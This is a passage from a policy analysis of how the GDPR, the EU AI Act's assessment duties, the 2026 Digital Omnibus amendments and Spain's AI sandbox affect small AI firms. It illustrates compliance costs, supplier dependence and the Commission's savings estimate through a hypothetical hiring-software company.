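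Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the research and concluded that the law had hurt smaller firms more than larger ones. In the UK, for instance, industries that the data-protection regulator scrutinised more closely had 12% less market entry and 13% more exit than other industries. The number of investments in young European technology firms fell by 26% compared with the US, and early-stage firms were among the most affected.

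Other results in the review are less clear or suggest the opposite. Koski and Valmari compared nearly 267,000 firms and found no clear overall effect on profit margins, although margins fell in industries that use a lot of data. In a German survey by Blind and colleagues, larger firms were more likely than small ones to say that data protection had helped or hindered their innovation. The GDPR also created work for new suppliers. By 2023 there were 368 vendors of privacy technology, nearly eight times as many as in 2017.

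### The part that applies to assessment lists

All parts of the GDPR took effect on the same day, so before-and-after studies can't easily separate their effects, as Johnson notes. The findings can still be sorted by likely cause.

| Cause | Evidence from the GDPR | Would an AI assessment list have the same effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed work: records, legal advice, new posts | 85% of German app developers named administrative burdens | Yes |
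| Buyers' fear of legal trouble | Websites kept Google and dropped smaller suppliers | Partly, where a buyer is responsible for the AI it buys |
| Costlier data | 22% increase for the average EU firm | Only slightly |
| Lost advertising income | 38% of German app developers with advertising | No |
| Requests for consent | Little effect on concentration among website suppliers | No |

The third row partly applies to AI because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, and larger datasets take longer to check. Otherwise only the first two rows apply to AI, and most of the precise GDPR numbers are in the other rows. The evidence on fixed work comes largely from surveys in which firms reported their own burden.

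The GDPR research therefore moderately supports the idea that assessment duties discourage small firms. It gives less support to the idea that these firms' customers then move to large providers, which only the website studies measured. Firm A's fixed costs under the AI Act could be much higher than those in the app study, because a typical app developer did not have to set up a quality management system, and the effect on the market could therefore be larger.

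### What a model's developer has to tell Firm A

Many small AI firms depend on a large company in a way that few app developers did, because they build their products on a general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. For example, Firm A might send each job application to such a model and turn the reply into a ranking.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required the developers of these models to give documents to firms that build on them. Models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The documents must cover:

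- the tasks the developer intends the model for and the uses it forbids
- the model's size, general design and licence
- the kinds of input and output it handles, and how much text it can take at once
- the technical means a firm needs to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data

The list is meant to help Firm A understand what the model can and can't do and meet its own duties. Developers may still protect their trade secrets and describe the training data in general terms. They must prepare more detailed documents, including their methods for detecting bias, but only for the authorities. Firm A can't learn from the list whether the model ranks women below equally qualified men. It has to test that itself because it is the provider of the hiring software.

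For high-risk systems, Article 25 adds a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access that the provider needs. Firm A's supplier is one of the world's largest companies, so Firm A will probably accept its standard terms rather than negotiate. Those terms can also limit the supplier's duties. If a shop turns a chatbot it bought into a tool for sorting job applicants, the original provider must normally help with documents, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

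### When a small firm changes the model

Firm A might also train the model further on its own past applications, which could make it a model developer with all the duties of one. As a rough limit, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that can't find out that figure can normally use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

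Firm A would be far below this limit. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word). If Firm A trains a model of 7 billion parameters on 50,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, it needs:

6 × 7 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about one five-thousandth of the limit, and a firm that exceeded it would have to document only its own changes. This rule spares small firms a heavy burden, but it doesn't affect Firm A's duties for the hiring software. The extra training may even add to those duties, since Firm A has to check its past job applications for bias before using them.

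### Ready-made documents and dependence

Firm A can save work by using a large supplier's documents for the part of its technical documentation that describes the model, and spend its time testing the ranking. If the supplier also provides test tools, logging and templates, Firm A's fixed cost falls further. A small model developer is less likely to offer all this, so Firm A has a reason to choose the large supplier even when the models are equally good.

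Changing supplier later is expensive because Firm A would need new documents and would have to rewrite part of its file and repeat its tests on bias and accuracy. Each additional model adds a fixed cost, so a small firm will tend to stay with one. Even then, the supplier can withdraw a version of the model or change its terms, and Firm A has to repeat the work.

Something similar happened in online advertising after the GDPR. Google brought several other advertising suppliers under its own contracts and handled their compliance, which meant less work for websites and gave them another reason to deal with Google.

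Firm A can run its own copy of an open-source model and keep the same version for as long as it likes, so it would depend less on a supplier. But it might have more paperwork to do itself, because the Act exempts most developers of open-source models from preparing the documents in Article 53. It would also have to run the model on its own machines or on rented ones, and large cloud companies supply much of the rented capacity.

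### Concentration before the high-risk rules

Large companies already led in generative AI by 2025, as ChatGPT's share in the German survey showed. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun, so they can't be the direct cause. Computing costs are a more obvious one, since training a leading model takes more computing power than any small firm could pay for. The companies with the most money can also hire the best-known researchers, and some can sell AI to customers who already use their office software or cloud services. Google's strong position in web technology also predated the GDPR. It held 29% of all links between sites and suppliers before the law and 32% a week after it.

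Rules can still affect small firms through their suppliers. In a survey by ACT | The App Association, an industry group, six in ten technology startups and SMEs in the EU and the UK reported delayed access to the newest AI models. Small firms can do little about these delays, because developers decide when to release their models in Europe. About half of the startups there actively used AI, compared with nearly two thirds in the US.

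Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (October 2025) described what is probably the same survey. In it, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or weakened features to comply with requirements, largely because of data handling and safety checks, and 60% had made no such changes.

This is one of the few signs that rules change what small firms build, but it's unclear whether the changes made the products safer or only less useful. The mention of "data handling" suggests much of the effect comes from the GDPR rather than any AI assessment. The figure combines the EU with the UK, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it can't show what that law did. An industry group that campaigns on regulation also has an interest in reporting high numbers.

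### Laws that apply only to the largest developers

Lawmakers can avoid much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small firms, as two American states have largely done. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

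New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. The developers it covers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Firm A, with €1 million in revenue and no model of its own, has no duties under either law. If these laws affect competition, they should slightly help smaller developers, because only the largest pay the full cost. Compliance costs are tiny for a developer with revenue in the billions. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of revenue for any of the largest developers.

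These laws show that an assessment duty doesn't have to burden small firms. They can spare small firms because the risks they address, such as help with biological weapons, come mostly from the most powerful models. But hiring software from a twelve-person firm can unfairly reject thousands of applicants, and a revenue threshold would leave those applicants without protection. Large developers could also pass the burden on to firms that build on their models, through higher prices or later releases. It's too early to tell whether they do, because one law is less than a year old and the other has not taken effect.

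### Measuring the effect of assessment duties alone

A good test would compare two kinds of software that small firms sell to the same customers, only one of which the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as software that ranks applicants and software that schedules interviews. The GDPR affects both because both handle personal data. Researchers would record each supplier's size, sales and products from before the Act's high-risk duties begin until several years afterwards. If small suppliers lost market share in ranking but not in scheduling, the duties would be a likely cause.

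Ranking software depends more on powerful AI than scheduling software does, so small suppliers might lose ground in ranking simply because large companies have better models. A second comparison, with ranking software in the US, would help rule out this explanation. It would have to exclude suppliers that also sell in Europe, since the app study showed that a European law can easily affect developers elsewhere.

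The EU's planned database of high-risk systems won't be enough to track a shift toward large providers. Providers will register their products only when the duties begin, so the database will contain nothing about the earlier market and will omit any product that a firm withdrew to avoid the rules. If Firm A removed its ranking function, for example, that function would never appear. Someone would have to list the suppliers now, before the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

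Contract bids could help distinguish between the two main explanations. If fixed costs are the problem, small suppliers will raise their prices or stop bidding, even for customers who never ask for documents. If buyers' preferences are the problem, small suppliers will keep bidding at similar prices and lose more often, especially where the customer asks for a completed assessment. Cheaper assessments would help in the first case. In the second, a small firm would gain more from a certificate that buyers trust as much as a large company's name.

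## The 2026 relief for small firms in the EU

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to try to make assessments cheaper for small firms and to give every provider of a high-risk system more time. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, where member states' governments vote, approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

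Parliament and the Council changed several parts of the proposal that matter to small firms. They set fixed dates and kept a duty to train staff and a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove. The Commission's estimate of the savings and some of the best-known criticism are about the Commission's original proposal.

### Later dates

The table shows the main changes of date in the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

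| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk parts of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

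Firm A, the twelve-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants, gets 16 more months to comply. Firm B, the shop that bought its chatbot, gains nothing from the first two rows of the table because it has no high-risk system.

The main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to write them in May 2023, but they missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Without a standard, Firm A would have to work out for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

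Under the original proposal, the high-risk rules would have started once the Commission decided that standards or other guidance were ready, or by a final date at the latest. The German AI Association objected that no company could plan around such a decision and asked for the two dates now in the law. It also wanted those dates to move automatically if the standards were late again. Parliament and the Council did not agree to that, so Firm A could still reach December 2027 without a standard to follow.

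### Products already on the market

The new dates matter even more for products that are already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The original Act had a similar rule, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off date and made clear that one unit is enough.

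Firm A can therefore keep selling its current ranking software after December 2027 without a conformity assessment. If it sells to a public authority such as a city council, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A startup that launches a rival product in January 2028 has to meet every requirement before its first sale. The rule protects firms already in the market, whether small or large, but puts newcomers, which are usually small, at a disadvantage.

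The relief also gives firms a reason not to change a product. Suppose Firm A finds that its software ranks older applicants too low and must redesign the ranking to fix this. If the new design counts as a significant change, the firm has to do the whole assessment. Discrimination law still applies to the old version, but a firm that wants to avoid the paperwork may put off the redesign.

The Omnibus doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant. This uncertainty is worse for a firm that builds on another company's model, because the supplier may withdraw the version the firm uses. The firm would then have to change its product, and might lose its protection as a result.

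### Lighter paperwork by size of firm

The Omnibus mostly passes existing relief up to the next size class.

| Relief for providers of high-risk systems | Microenterprises | Other SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler quality management system | Already had it | New | No |
| Short form for the technical documentation | Already had it | Already had it | New |
| Lower of the two maximum fines | Already had it | Already had it | New, except for banned practices |

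The first row matters most to Firm A, which was three employees too large for simpler quality management under the original Act. Setting up and running a quality management system made up most of the firm's cost in the 2021 estimates. The relief applies only to SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises, which broadly means that no other company owns a quarter or more of the SME and that it owns no such stake in another company. The EU definition makes exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds. A startup that sold a 30% stake to a large software company would lose the relief, even if it gained no compliance staff.

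Nobody can yet say how much simpler the system will be. The Commission has to write guidelines on which parts a firm may simplify, and the law sets no deadline for them. The guidelines must not lower the level of protection. The German AI Association points out that inspection bodies consult guidance far more than the law itself, and asks for concrete benchmarks and examples from particular sectors.

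The Commission also has to produce the short form for technical documentation, again without a deadline. A firm that uses it must still cover every item on the Act's list, but more briefly. Inspection bodies must accept the form, so small firms should have fewer disputes with them. The German AI Association represents the companies that would fill in the form, but it warns against making it so short that inspectors learn nothing from it. A template for the plan to monitor a product after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before Firm A's duties begin.

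Small mid-caps gain the short form and lower fines. For one with €150 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €4.5 million. The German AI Association had complained of a "cliff effect", where a company loses all its relief when one funding round or a period of fast hiring pushes it over the SME limit. The Omnibus raises the staff limit for some of this relief to 750. Simpler quality management is still limited to SMEs, though all providers may keep their procedures in proportion to their size.

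The Omnibus will let authorities fine a supplier that breaks its duty under Article 25 to agree in writing what information and access it will give a provider. The threat of a fine may help Firm A get answers from a large model developer that it could not get just by asking. The German AI Association had also asked for a measure to stop large customers from using contracts to pass their own duties down to firms like Firm A, but the Omnibus does not include one.

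### A softer duty to train staff

The AI Act's training duty, in force since February 2025, was the only part of the law that clearly concerned Firm B's own employees. The Commission wanted to end this duty for firms and instead require governments and the Commission itself to encourage training.

The final law keeps the duty but weakens it. Firms must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff who use AI, but need not guarantee that any given employee reaches a particular level. Firm B could probably make a reasonable start by spending an hour on the chatbot's typical mistakes and on which customer data may be entered into it. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, the kind of help small firms rated highest in surveys.

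The Omnibus left the stricter rule for deployers of high-risk systems unchanged, so an employer that uses Firm A's software must still put a competent person in charge of oversight.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

The rule most likely to change a product, rather than its paperwork, lets firms use sensitive personal data to check for bias. Firm A may need to know some applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its software disadvantages a particular group. Data-protection law treats this information as sensitive and normally forbids its use, but the AI Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the exception into a part of the Act that applies now, so Firm A can use it while preparing for 2027. It also extended the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, without obliging them to test for bias.

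To use sensitive data under the exception, a firm must show that other data, including artificial data, would not work. It must also restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A twelve-person firm may find these conditions hard to meet, and the ban on sharing the data could make it difficult to hire an outside tester. The German AI Association wanted the law to allow the use of sensitive data where "necessary", but the final text requires that it be "strictly necessary". Firm A doesn't need the exception to compare men with women, because data-protection law doesn't class sex as sensitive data.

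### What the savings estimate is worth

The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year. It said in the same paper that no reliable figures existed for what firms were spending, because most of the Act did not yet apply. The table shows how the Commission reached this estimate and what happened to each measure.

| Measure in the proposal | Calculation | Saving per year | Final law |
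|---|---|---|---|
| No training duty for firms | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Softer duty kept |
| Later dates for high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Adopted with fixed dates |
| Fewer staff at national authorities | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Adopted with exceptions |
| Short documentation form for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
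| No registration of systems exempt from the high-risk label | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million | Registration kept, with fewer details |
| Simpler quality management for SMEs | about 7,000 firms | no value given | Adopted |

The training duty accounted for half to three quarters of the total saving, depending on the end of the range. The Commission assumed that the duty cost €1,000 per firm and that every AI-using firm with at least ten staff was spending this money because of the law. But many small German firms trained nobody shortly before the duty began, and a firm that kept ignoring the duty saves nothing when it becomes lighter. Because the final law keeps a softer duty, most of the training saving is now doubtful. Without that saving, the total is €74 million to €210 million a year.

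Nearly all of the rest comes from the later dates. The Commission reasoned that compliance costs more without harmonised standards, and took the increase from its small survey of AI Pact companies. Of those that answered, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 27% expected 20 to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission didn't publish the calculation behind its average of 34%, but this one reproduces it exactly:

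(20% × 80) + (13.33% × 65) + (26.67% × 35) + (40% × 0) = 34

If this is how the Commission got its result, it counted every company that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out raises the average expected increase to 57%, and the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year. So few companies answered that the result would shift by tens of millions of euros if two or three of them had replied differently.

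The paper also lists this saving as recurring, although it ends when the rules begin. Over the 16 months it would total at most €91 million to €272 million, and only if the standards are ready by then. However, the Commission left out the basic cost of compliance, which firms can also put off until the new date.

The Commission seems to have miscalculated the saving for small mid-caps. It started with 38,000 such firms and said that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of these developers have a high-risk system. These figures give about 520 firms, but the published number is 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41%. The corrected saving is about €1 million a year instead of €2.5 million, which hardly affects the total. The assumed saving of €2,000 per system is a quarter of the €8,000 that the 2021 study allowed for documents and information to users.

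Simpler quality management could be worth far more, but the Commission did not estimate its monetary value. Under the 2021 formula, setting up a quality management system costs a firm of 12 about €45,000 to €90,000. If the new guidelines cut that by a quarter, the rate the Commission assumed for documents, each firm would save €11,000 to €22,000, a one-time saving of €78 million to €157 million across 7,000 firms. This is only an illustration, since the guidelines may allow much less. But it suggests that the official total leaves out the part of the law that is most useful to firms like A.

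Critics also object to the Commission's method. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, argues that the Commission counted savings and ignored costs. Governments would have had to pay for the training that firms no longer provided, for example, and authorities would have found it harder to supervise systems missing from the EU database. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had also spent money that their slower competitors could now save. Parliament and the Council dealt with much of the first two objections by keeping the duties, but the delay still benefits firms that had prepared less than those that had not.

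The German AI Association welcomed the Omnibus on AI partly because of projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the Commission's whole digital package, which also includes changes to data and cybersecurity law. The AI part accounts for well under half of the savings.

### Too little relief or too much

Many business groups wanted the EU to go further. In the European Economic and Social Committee's *Digital Omnibus*, Heiko Willems, who represents employers on the advisory committee, called the package only a first step. The committee asked for lighter rules where companies sell to other companies. Firm A would benefit, because its customers are employers. But its software might unfairly reject job applicants, who are not its customers, so the type of customer is a poor guide to the risk.

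Other complaints from business have less to do with small firms. Euronews (2025) quotes an industry group that wanted a higher computing threshold for the strictest rules on AI models, which only developers of very large models reach. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated. They were talking about a dozen or so bills in fields from defence to farming.

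Consumer groups and campaigners, by contrast, criticised the proposal for weakening protections. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews that it was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, criticises the EU for reopening the Act before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. The delay leaves applicants ranked by hiring software without the Act's protection for 16 more months, and for longer if the employer uses a product that was already on the market.

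Trade unionists are most worried about machinery. The Omnibus takes machines out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. They write that machinery law has no AI-specific rules on training data or cybersecurity to cover such a case, and that nobody knows how complete the replacement rules will be.

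The AI Act's own rules for regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, so moving machinery to another law does not by itself create a gap. A gap would open if the Commission were late or wrote weaker rules. A small machine builder has one rulebook to follow instead of two, but it can't start preparing until it has seen the new one.

Legal scholars have criticised the Omnibus for changing too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's problems lie in its design and that the new dates do not fix them. The standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so they may be too general to help anyone. Too few inspection bodies may also be qualified to check products under several laws at once. Raposo expects the uncertainty to favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it".

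This describes Firm A's position on standards fairly, but it understates the value of the time available. A twelve-person firm that learns in 2026 that its product is high-risk can spread the work over more than a year and do much of it, such as testing for bias and keeping records, before any standard exists. The description is less fair on quality management, where the Omnibus did change what one duty requires of SMEs.

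The Jacques Delors Centre wants to protect the rules and Raposo finds them excessive, but both argue that unclear rules help large companies, which can afford to interpret them. The European Digital SME Alliance, a small-business association that the Centre quotes, asked the Commission to avoid "new advantages for foreign tech incumbents". The Good Lobby, a campaign group, makes a similar argument about people affected by AI, who may be least able to navigate a complicated system and challenge a decision. Nobody has yet measured either effect for the AI Act.

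### Spain's sandbox

Simpler forms reduce the work a firm has to do. A regulatory sandbox helps with that work by letting the firm develop or test a system under the authorities' guidance. Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox, well before the high-risk rules applied.

On 23 December 2024, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) opened applications for a scheme aimed especially at SMEs and startups, and closed them a month later. It received 44 applications and chose 12 high-risk systems (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). Participants were to get training and public advice on the Act's duties, then analyse and adapt their systems.

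Most of the participants were probably small. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) announced that up to 18 SMEs and 6 startups would take part, including one French organisation. It is unclear whether the startups were among the 18 SMEs. There were more firms than systems, probably because several firms worked together on some systems. One participant, Made of Genes, brought software that combines medical history with laboratory and genetic data to estimate a person's risk of diseases such as diabetes.

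The programme held its first meeting in April 2025 and its closing event in June 2026. By then 11 of the 12 systems had completed it, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). That is a good completion rate for about 14 months of extra work, but the firms had volunteered and competed for their places, so they were probably better prepared than most. Completion also shows only that a firm did the work. Finding out whether its system became safer or fairer would require running the same tests before and after the programme.

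The sandbox also had to produce guidance for firms that didn't get in. In December 2025 AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, published 16 guides based on the participants' experience. The data-protection authority, the central bank and the aviation safety agency were also involved in the sandbox, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025). The guides are not binding and offer different levels of detail for different firms. AESIA expects a Commission working group to use them as a basis for European guidance.

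According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), guides 3 to 15 in the set each cover one subject, such as risk management or human oversight. Guide 16 is the manual for a checklist that a firm uses to judge how far it complies, find the gaps and plan how to close them. Spain's alternative to relief thus produced another assessment list. Unlike ALTAI, it follows the binding requirements, and the people who wrote it had watched firms try to meet them on real products.

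The length of AESIA's guides may put small firms off. The *Guía documentación técnica*, on technical documentation, runs to more than 50 pages, with a self-assessment questionnaire near the end. If the other twelve technical guides are as long, the full set has more than 650 pages. In the Commission's survey of very small firms, templates were more popular than guidance documents. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* is a better place to start, since it explains the Act through invented examples of high-risk systems. AESIA (2025) also planned to update the guides once the Omnibus had passed, so firms that followed the first edition will have to check what has changed.

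### Sandboxes in other countries

Most other member states are not yet where Spain was in 2025. The Omnibus gave them an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up a sandbox, and lets several countries share one. Data-protection authorities in France and Norway already had experience with sandboxes that covered AI projects, but those dealt with privacy law, not the AI Act's full list of requirements.

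The new deadline for opening sandboxes falls only four months before the rules for hiring software begin. Spain's programme took more than a year, so a hiring software firm that joined a similar one on the day of the deadline would still be in it when those rules took effect. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of Spain's size, they would take in only 324 systems, while the Commission's assumptions imply that about 7,400 firms provide high-risk AI. Most small providers would have to rely on whatever the sandboxes published.

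The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. The Commission planned for three full-time staff to run it. Raposo and the German AI Association welcome the priority for small firms, but few such firms are likely to qualify, because the sandbox covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. Firm A, which would build on someone else's model, would have to apply to a national sandbox.

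Raposo doubts that many firms will volunteer for close attention from regulators, because they get little beyond advice in return. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm its system causes. But Spain received 44 applications before there were any high-risk rules to be fined under, so advice was apparently enough to attract those firms.

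The German AI Association asked for a stronger reward for completing a sandbox, a presumption that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Omnibus doesn't include this presumption. Firm A would leave the sandbox with a report that the authorities must take into account, but it would still have to carry out its own conformity assessment.
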